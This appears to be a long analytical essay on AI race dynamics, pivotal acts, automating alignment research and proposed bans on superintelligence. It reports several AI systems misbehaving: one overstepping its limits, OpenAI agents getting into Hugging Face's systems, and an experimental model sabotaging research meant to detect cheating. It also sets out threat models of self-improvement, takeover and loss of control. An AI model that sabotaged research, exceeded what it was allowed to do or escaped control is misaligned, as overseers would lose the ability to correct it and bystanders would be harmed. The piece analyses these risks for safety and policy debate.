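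Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the difference between succeeding and watching an equally safe rival succeed. The team pays for this in the cases where it would have won anyway, which make up a fraction 1/*n* of the total, because its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

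*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ at 1 and *e* at 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80 percent of the time.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits its safety level, which equals the lead divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival therefore runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 2, so that skill matters more than corner-cutting.

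| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether skipping a safety precaution would change who wins, and it usually wouldn't. Two teams that know they are close in capability can be sure that it would. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak.

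When enmity is low and corner-cutting makes a large difference, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when teams know everyone's capability and 78 percent when they know only their own. Complete ignorance is still the safest condition throughout, but it is hard to see how AI companies could return to it, because they publish benchmark scores with every release and outside groups rank them within days.

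The model leaves out several things that would make a race safer. In a comment on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggests that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective. This is partly right. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it overstepped its limits, and customers have little use for an agent that does that. But customers mainly notice frequent faults. They can't tell a product with a one in a million chance of catastrophe from one with a one in a thousand chance, so developers gain little commercially from making the safer one.

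### The unilateralist's curse

Even without competition, one developer may do what the others wouldn't. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When people share the same goals but any one of them can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and that person has probably made the largest mistake.

Suppose releasing a certain AI would be harmful, with a value of −1. Ten teams each estimate that value, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A team releases the AI if its estimate is above zero. Each team has about a 16 percent chance of releasing it, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82 percent. If the teams released it only when the average of their estimates was above zero, the chance of release would be less than 0.1 percent.

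Maxwell thinks this is a particular danger in his alchemy story, because people who don't understand why a system works may reasonably disagree about whether it is reliable. Averaging the teams' judgments helps much less if they all make the same error. It also works only if every team agrees to abide by the result, and a team that thinks the others are too timid has a reason to refuse.

### How far behind are the others?

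The argument also assumes that less careful developers can catch up. Catching up is easiest to measure among open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once such a model is public, its developer can't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into a single capability index. On this index, it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so open models have not been steadily catching up on this measure. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, on which the lag was about seven months.

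The British government's AI Security Institute has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run.

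These figures may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, by the people who run the private benchmark WeirdML, found that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that were true of Epoch's index, the real lag would be nearly eight months. Private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

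A later model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. It was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. If so, a follower that learns from the leaders' models would slow down if the leaders stopped, and nobody can assume that it would reach a smarter-than-human system four months after they gave up trying.

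Researchers also disagree about how quickly training gets cheaper. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, and that the true figure could be between five and 14 months. At the central estimate, better methods alone would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.6 million in four years. The cost would fall to about $130,000 if it halved every five months, and to $9 million if it halved every 14.

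In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued that most of the past gains came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If so, the average gain overstates how much a small group with few computers benefits from progress. Falling costs also help people repeat what others have done, but being first has become more expensive. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016.

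The evidence suggests that a lone hobbyist is unlikely to build the first smarter-than-human system. A large company or a state is much more likely to do so. Smaller groups could follow within months or a few years, unless whoever built the first one used that time to stop them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety policy shows how this reasoning affects a developer that wants to be careful. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the company promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

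This is close to the leader's rule in the race model, where a team can take precautions only to the extent that it is ahead. A single company can also easily defend it, because stopping alone means giving up its business for a small reduction in risk. In the example with nine careful developers and one careless one, a careful developer that stops on its own lowers the ten-year risk from 87 to 86 percent.

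But if all nine stop, the risk falls to 69 percent. This is very unlikely if each company will stop only when it has a significant lead, because when several are a few months apart, none has such a lead and all can keep going without breaking their own rules. Anthropic's original pledge didn't depend on what competitors did, which could have put it at a disadvantage but gave other companies something to match. Anthropic may be right that a unilateral pause would achieve little. Even so, its decision is evidence for the counterargument, because one of the developers most concerned about safety concluded that it couldn't commit to stopping regardless of what competitors did.

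Companies sometimes hold back a product under pressure, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but withholding one product for a while is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up on developing more capable ones.

### How far ahead could one system get?

A single failure might do only limited damage if every unsafe system faced thousands of equally capable safe ones. So the argument depends on how large a lead the unsafe system could build up, which depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. Suppose capability doubles at a steady rate on some suitable scale, and the leading system is four months ahead of the next.

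| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 week | More than 100,000 times |

The length of the tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a developer with a four-month lead would have a system that can complete tasks twice as long as its rivals' systems can, which is valuable but hardly enough to take over the world.

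Yudkowsky expects something more like the bottom row once an AI can improve itself. He compares it to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom causes *k* others to split. If each improvement to the AI makes possible *k* further improvements of the same size, then one improvement eventually produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*).

The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. So a project could work for years with *k* a little below 1, make one ordinary advance that takes it above 1, and leave everyone else behind before they could respond. Tallinn made the same point to Karnofsky, calling such takeoffs "one-way transitions" that people could neither steer nor reverse.

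The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008. He agreed that AI could make the economy grow far faster, perhaps doubling every month or so. But he expected the growth to involve many firms and machines, as it did after the invention of farming and industry. In his view, a powerful mind consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. Firms buy these from each other, copy them and lose them to competitors, so he thought a small project was unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world.

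Hanson's argument depends on ideas spreading quickly as well as widely. In the table, a doubling time of one month turns a four-month lead into a 16-fold advantage. Rivals would have to be no more than a month behind to keep the leader's advantage within a factor of two. Trade and copying might shorten the lag that much, but a company that uses its best AI only internally would be much harder to copy.

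Christiano also expects gradual change, for a different reason. Many people will be trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, somebody will have built one that is slightly worse and already very valuable. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the present rate, so even a slow takeoff would be dramatic. But people would see it coming, and most would have access to systems nearly as good as the best.

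Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a test of their views because their near-term predictions were similar. They did disagree about when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2022, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should have raised the probability of Yudkowsky's to at least 67 percent on this result alone, but a single question about mathematics is weak evidence about whether an AI could outgrow the world.

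So far, competition between AI companies has looked more like what Hanson and Christiano described. Several companies have models of similar ability. Scores have leapt on particular tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, but no developer has moved far ahead of the others. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it may seem, because his prediction concerns what happens once AIs do most of the work of improving AI. Claude led only about a quarter of that work at Anthropic, by the company's own estimate.

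### Can one failure be enough in a gradual world?

In 2013 Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters of increasing size that people could chart neatly. The incidents of 2026 have begun to look like such a series, and OpenAI and Anthropic changed their procedures in response. But he worried that the disaster that matters would come only after an AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and that smaller accidents would not prepare anyone for it.

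Gradual change doesn't guarantee safety either. In a contest for money or computing power, one unsafe system among 100 equally capable ones would have about 1 percent of the total and would probably lose. But it could still succeed where attack is easier than defence. If it designs 100 dangerous viruses, and each has a 1 percent chance of getting past every defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, even if the other 99 systems are perfectly safe.

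The systems may also fail together, as hundreds of copies of a few OpenAI models did in the attack on Hugging Face. Christiano himself has described a gradual catastrophe in which people hand over more and more decisions to AIs that pursue slightly wrong goals, until people can no longer regain control. Ordinary developers would bring about that disaster together, even if none of them were exceptionally careless.

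The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of these scenarios overestimate how quickly any AI could change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, making products from it and getting people to use them. The last step can take decades. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace in important uses, which would give institutions time to adapt. They consider it difficult and harmful to try to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, and would rather make society resilient to failures.

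They are probably right about how slowly hospitals and banks will let an AI make their important decisions. But an unsafe system can harm people who haven't adopted it. Hugging Face had not agreed to let OpenAI's agents into its systems. Slow adoption may even make matters worse if attackers start using new models before defenders do.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, for example to find and repair flaws in software before anyone exploits them. Whether this works depends on how far other developers lag behind the leaders. Suppose a hospital uses the best closed model to look for weaknesses as soon as the model comes out, and needs six months to repair them all. If an open model with the same skills appears after eight months, the hospital finishes with two months to spare. If it appears after four, attackers have two months to find weaknesses the hospital has not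 yet repaired.

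## Could a safe limited AI protect against the systems others build?

People who trust limited AI can argue that it could protect against unsafe systems built by less careful developers. Its owners might use it to stop every other AI project, finish the research on friendliness in time, or fix the weaknesses that an unsafe system would exploit.

### Acts that end the danger

Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" to mean an action that lastingly removes the danger. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes his definition, an act that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later", and warns against stretching the term. A law that compensates factory workers injured by robots may be good, but it isn't a pivotal act, because it doesn't stop anyone from building a smarter-than-human system.

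In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what a pivotal act would require. Yudkowsky said that in the best case, only a few developers would have AGI for three months to two years, and one of them would have to use it during that time to prevent the others from destroying the world. His example was to build microscopic self-replicating machines that work in the open air and melt every GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI. He said he didn't plan to do this, but chose the example because it was about as powerful and as politically unacceptable as the act he had in mind.

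In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky argues that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would still stop the next ones. He measures a plan's danger by the thinking it requires of the AI, not by how alarming the actions look. By this measure, persuading every government to ban large AI projects may be more dangerous than melting chips, though it sounds much milder, because the AI would have to understand people well enough to manipulate them.

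Yudkowsky applies the same rule to the AI's own searches. An AI designing a water pump can usually confine its search to engineering. If it searches for any way to get the pump built, the search also covers finance, law and ways to pressure suppliers. He wants such unrestricted searches to be rare and visible, with programmers permitting each one and checking the results before the AI continues.

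In 2022 Yudkowsky set a far lower standard than full friendliness. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he wasn't asking for proof or for exact human values. He thought almost all the difficulty lay in getting from near-certain extinction to any real chance of survivors.

### The AI Nanny

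In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers that would hold back more powerful AI. By the singularity, he means the creation of dramatically superhuman AI and the upheaval that would follow. The Nanny would delay the singularity until people understood how to make it go well, or prevent it forever. It would also guard against dangerous uses of nanotechnology and synthetic biology. In an earlier essay, Goertzel called such a system "powerful yet limited" and said it was probably feasible.

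*Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, lists some of the parts Goertzel suggested, including a global surveillance network connected to the Nanny. He also wanted the Nanny to hand over control within 200 years and to avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. To follow that last rule, the Nanny would have to predict what people would think if they were better informed, which is a simpler version of the question behind coherent extrapolated volition.

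*Nanny AI* also reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. The length of the Nanny's job supports their argument, because it has to act on its own for decades, which makes it a sovereign rather than a task AI that melts the chips and stops. If it had a one in 1,000 chance each year of going badly wrong, the chance of failure over 200 years would be 18 percent.

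A weaker version would use narrow AI to look for secret data centres and leave the decisions to people. That is much easier to make safe, but those people would need the power to close any it found.

### Too weak or too dangerous?

In his published emails with Karnofsky, Tallinn asked in June 2011 whether teams with narrow AI could become powerful enough to delay or block AGI, perhaps by setting up a world government that controlled everything. He put the probability "significantly below 50%" for two reasons. Rivals could attack such a team in whatever fields its AIs were bad at. And to control a world full of intelligent people, the team would have to predict them, which he thought was no easier than programming.

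Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning something an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop every other laboratory from destroying the world. A sponge is perfectly safe, he said, but building one doesn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous can't do much that people couldn't do already, and people don't know how to stop every rival. An AI that could stop them must have found a method nobody had thought of, and a machine able to do that is dangerous if its goals are bad.

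His argument leaves out the possibility that a weak AI could achieve things people can't, simply because there could be so many copies of it. People fail at some tasks because they aren't clever enough and at others because nobody will pay for the work. Suppose 50,000 important programs each need two years of expert inspection. That is 100,000 years of work, or $20 billion at $200,000 a year, and there aren't enough experts to do it. An AI no more capable than one of those experts could do it if running enough copies were cheap enough. But no one has described a task of this kind that would stop a determined state from building AGI.

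Ngo instead asked how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would be, meaning how inclined and equipped it would be to pursue goals in the world. He argued that people took over the planet without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, because evolution had selected them for surviving and competing with one another. Developers train AIs on different things, so an AI might become much better than people at science while remaining worse at seizing power.

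Yudkowsky replied that the two abilities have more in common than they seem to. Any system that learns to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones, because the same skills work for both. A developer could perhaps get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but then safety would depend on its goals rather than on limits to its abilities.

He allowed for an exception. If aliens promised to save the world in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, it might be possible to train a shallow system to find one. It would memorise a huge number of patterns in proofs and search very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He also thought that an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on fields like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's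 level.

Whether a limited AI is safe depends on the kind of task it is given as well as the task's difficulty. An AI could conceivably make a billion dollars with a special-purpose program for trading shares. If it has to make the money by launching a new product in a crowded market, it must outwit competitors, and an AI that can do that is not far from being able to outwit its owners. Stopping every other AI project is much more like launching the product than trading shares.

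The evidence since 2021 is mixed. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, long before any AI could have taken over the world, which fits Ngo's view. But they were general language models, the kind companies also use for programming and hacking, which looks more like Yudkowsky's red and blue cars. Yudkowsky conceded in the conversation that he hadn't had much luck explaining what scientific ability and the ability to seize power have in common, so this part of his case rests heavily on his intuition.

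### What rivals do when they hear of the plan

In *Pivotal act intentions* (2022), the safety researcher Andrew Critch considers an institution that aims to find a way for itself or a future ally to shut down every other AGI project by force. He argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone has the machine to carry it out, because other people react to the plan.

Suppose, for example, that a rival's project is worth 10 units to it, and that it could protect the project by sabotaging the leader, at a loss of 2 units. If the rival sees a 5 percent chance that the leader will shut the project down, it expects to lose 0.5 units on average by doing nothing, so it leaves the leader alone. If the leader's plan becomes known and the chance rises to 50 percent, the expected loss rises to 5 units, and sabotage becomes the better choice. The rival also has more reason to skip precautions in order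 to finish first. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this corresponds to greater enmity between teams, which makes each team less careful.

Secrecy helps only until somebody leaks the plan, and a secret plan is likely to alarm governments more than an open one. An army that learned that a private company planned to disable every computer chip on Earth would have good reason to seize the company first.

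In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes Yudkowsky's claim that there is no pivotal weak act and agrees with it. But he thinks many institutions could reach the same outcome through a distributed process, and that aiming for this would create safer relations between laboratories and armed forces than if one laboratory planned to act alone. He admits that it would require solving a great many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

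The less careful developer remains just as dangerous, but his objection adds a risk that advocates of pivotal acts tend to leave out. A plan to stop ten projects that causes three of them to hurry makes an early disaster more likely in exchange for a chance of preventing a later one.

### Using AI to finish the research

Karnofsky had a more peaceful use in mind. He told Tallinn in 2011 that the teams he expected to overtake the Singularity Institute wouldn't have to conquer the world, because they could study the same questions and quickly discover everything the institute had, and far more. He compared the institute to people who know nothing about bombs trying to think of ideas that might help the bomb squad when it comes.

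At the 2013 meeting, he accepted that somebody might have to solve the philosophical problems of friendliness. But according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he said the right laboratory for this is one "where you're able to poke your AI". He thought the chance of success without such tools was practically zero, and that with them the problem might become orders of magnitude easier but still be almost impossibly hard.

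He was right about the value of having a real system to experiment on. Researchers trained a model on insecure code, asked it questions, and found that the training had made it say that AIs should rule over people. Nobody in 2013 could have worked that out from theory alone.

Yudkowsky replied that there might be no time left, and also that the helpers might not be safe. In MIRI's list of disagreements, he says it isn't clear that anyone can develop AIs that are both safe and extremely helpful with these problems. Ngo raised the idea with him again in 2021, suggesting that AI might "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can", where alignment means getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky answered that this would be one of the most dangerous pivotal acts to attempt, because the AI would have to write the code of other AIs and model human psychology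 in great detail. He would rather have it design microscopic machines. He thought that anyone who could safely use an AI for alignment research could first use a less dangerous one to carry out some other pivotal act.

Ngo suggested that an AI that solves intellectual problems is safer than one that tries to achieve things in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call the task. He expected a workable system to spend 98 percent of its effort avoiding dangerous subjects it didn't need to think about, and 2 percent thinking about a dangerous subject it did need without inventing something lethal.

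### Can people check the helper's work?

The best case is a result that people can check without trusting its author. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't care what had produced a mathematical proof, as long as it wasn't a hostile superintelligence that could break out of its confinement. A simple program can check each step, so a dishonest author gains nothing by cheating. But nobody has reduced "this AI is safe" to a theorem, and choosing the right theorem is a large part of the research.

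Amodei proposed limiting the helper's influence by restricting how much it remembers and how many rounds of advice it can give before people change its design. Yudkowsky replied with an example in which engineers build an airliner wing that an AI designed, wipe the AI's memory, and ask it to design the rest of the plane around that wing. For the plane to fly, the AI has to arrive at much the same overall plan as before. Whatever led it to manipulate the engineers the first time would lead it to do so again.

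The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the whole strategy in a 2025 essay, *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* He thinks it has a real chance of working, but could fail if people can't judge the AIs' research, if the AIs deliberately sabotage it, or if there isn't enough time. He distinguishes empirical research, such as testing whether a training method reduces deception, from conceptual research, such as arguing about how a much more intelligent system would behave. People can often check empirical research by running an experiment, but conceptual research is harder to judge because no experiment settles it in advance. He therefore suggests automating empirical research first and using the results to supervise AIs on the conceptual questions.

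Suppose an AI proposes many safety methods, and human reviewers accept 90 percent of the sound ones. The table shows how much the reviewers can trust the methods they accept.

| Share of proposals that are sound | Share of flawed proposals that reviewers accept | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% |

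The bottom row resembles mathematics, where reviewers accept almost no false proofs, and the row above it resembles a field where reviewers do little better than guess. A deceptive AI would raise the figure in the middle column by writing flawed proposals that look sound. Asking it for more proposals wouldn't help, since the share of good ones among those accepted would stay the same.

Sabotage is also a practical concern. In 12 percent of runs, the model that Anthropic allowed to learn cheating in 2025 tried to undermine research on detecting cheating. At that rate, a project that depended on 20 such tasks would have a 92 percent chance of at least one attempt, if the attempts were independent. Anthropic produced that model deliberately for an experiment, so the figure doesn't apply to the models people use. But the experiment shows that an ordinary kind of training fault can damage the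 work meant to find such faults.

Time is the remaining problem. Suppose solving friendliness would take 20 years at human speed, and AI does 90 percent of the work 100 times as fast. The AI's share then takes a little over two months, but the people's share still takes two years, so the project takes longer than even the longest period Yudkowsky allowed. If people need to do only 2 percent of the work, the total falls to about seven months, which is soon enough for a two-year lead but not a three-month one. A team in a hurry can save the most time by checking less, but checking is what protects it from a bad helper.

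Success would also leave the team with a design for a safe AI while others were still building unsafe ones. Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that a team with a half-trusted AI under human supervision should use the AI's abilities to get out of that position, not to remake the galaxy.

### Repairing weaknesses first

Defence is an easier job for a limited AI. The AI doesn't have to stop anyone or settle any philosophical question, and engineers can test most of its work. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year contest, ending in August 2025, in which AI systems searched widely used software for planted flaws. The seven finalists together found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43, without human help.

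How much this protects anyone depends on who attacks. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its makers use the best available model to find and fix 90 of them.

| Attacker's model | Chance of finding each remaining flaw | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the defenders' | 1% | 10% |
| Different but about as good | 10% | 65% |
| Much better | 50% | 99.9% |

Attackers who use the same model as the defenders do badly, because it tends to miss the same flaws. A different model of similar quality may find flaws the first one missed. Repairing 90 percent of the flaws is almost useless against a much better model, since the attacker needs only one. So early access works well against followers who are catching up, but badly against a smarter-than-human system that has moved ahead of everyone, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

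Even against followers, defenders have less time than they had in 2025, because open models now match the hacking skills of closed ones within four to seven months, according to the AI Security Institute. If a software maker needed two months to find the flaws in its software and one month to fix them, and its customers took another three months to install the fixes, the six months in total would often be too long.

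If AI cuts the time for finding the flaw and writing the repair to a week, the total falls to a little over three months, and the defenders finish in time again. Installation then accounts for almost all the delay, and it is the step AI speeds up least. A hospital can't restart its machines whenever a repair arrives, and some devices never receive repairs. Releasing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so customers who are slow to install the repair may be in more danger than before its release.

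The delays are longer outside computing. A program can be copied to a million machines in an hour, but every dose of a vaccine has to be made in a factory and delivered. Even if an AI designs a vaccine very quickly, people will still be exposed for months, and an attacker may need to release a virus only once.

Defenders also get a head start only if they have the dangerous model before it can attack anyone. Hugging Face didn't have that chance in July 2026, because the attack on it came from OpenAI's own tests.

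## Can laws and agreements restrain the less careful developer?

Defensive AI can at best reduce the damage after somebody has built an unsafe system. Governments could instead permit limited AI and forbid anyone to build AI that exceeds those limits. The more useful limited AI is, the less society would lose under such a ban, because hospitals and laboratories could keep using it.

The shortest proposal of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures. The statement leaves lawmakers to decide what to ban and how to enforce the ban.

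### Where to draw the line

A law could define forbidden systems by their capabilities, their autonomy, or the computing power used to train them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, starts with capability. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

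A system's capability makes it dangerous, but regulators can measure that capability only after somebody has trained the system, and nobody can safely test whether it could destroy humanity. The result also depends on how they test, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out another difficulty. Computers already beat people at many tasks, so regulators would have to decide how many more a system must do better than people before it counts as exceeding human ability.

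Aguirre's proposal also considers autonomy. But autonomy is so easy to add to a chatbot that enforcing a law that restricted only autonomy would require monitoring everyone who used a general model.

Computing power is a cruder measure, but inspectors can estimate it before training begins. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the Sanders bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new federal department had safety rules in place. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the same threshold poses a "systemic risk" and needs extra safeguards.

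### MIRI's change of strategy

The most detailed plan for a worldwide ban comes from MIRI, which once hoped to protect the world by building a Friendly AI first. It began an engineering-heavy research programme in 2017 and judged by late 2020 that it had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had lost hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time, and after the release of ChatGPT the public had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but they knew of no plan with better odds.

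Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out MIRI's draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition and enforce three levels of control on new training runs:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
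| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |

The upper limit is strict enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a freely downloadable Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the draft exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

### What inspectors could check

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Under the draft, governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, electricity use, informers and inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

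If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 chips need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, while 16,000 chips need about a day and a half. So a group gains little by hiding one small cluster, because training quickly takes a building full of chips, which is much harder to hide.

This works only while training requires a lot of computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a run that once took 10^24 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and the 16 chips could finish it in 18 days. Gundlach and colleagues argued that the gains may be smaller for projects with so few chips, but any steady gain would eventually make a fixed limit ineffective. A single discovery can also equal years of ordinary progress, as the transformer, the design behind today's language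 models, equaled about two.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, which it calls regrettable but necessary. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. But a researcher can have an idea without buying any equipment, so compliance with the research restrictions would be far harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

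Published models are another gap in the draft. It controls training, on the assumption that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous to run. If a developer published a model that dangerous before the agreement took effect, governments would have to control every computer capable of running it. This is the best argument for acting early, since a ban can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

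States are the hardest to restrain. A government can hide a project from foreign inspectors, or leave the agreement and use its monitored data centres for training. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could do the latter quickly if the chips still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force a state to spend a decade rebuilding, but everybody would lose the benefits of today's AI. If a state defies the ban, the draft provides for diplomacy and sanctions, and then for unspecified means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work.

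### Slowing down instead of stopping

Employees of the leading AI companies made a milder request on 28 July 2026. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both men's companies endorsed the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a pause. The signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing the research, because competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.

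Amodei went further in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified.

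Amodei had thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. By 2026 he considered the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believed that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. Karnofsky had made much the same argument in 2013. Yudkowsky had warned that there might not be time for such study, and Amodei now wanted governments to help secure it.

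On 30 November Amodei turned this into an outline for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that the government could block models it judged unsafe. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research.

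The mathematician Olle Häggström thought a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that a self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Even these totals overstate the delay, because the company can keep using its previous model for research while it waits.

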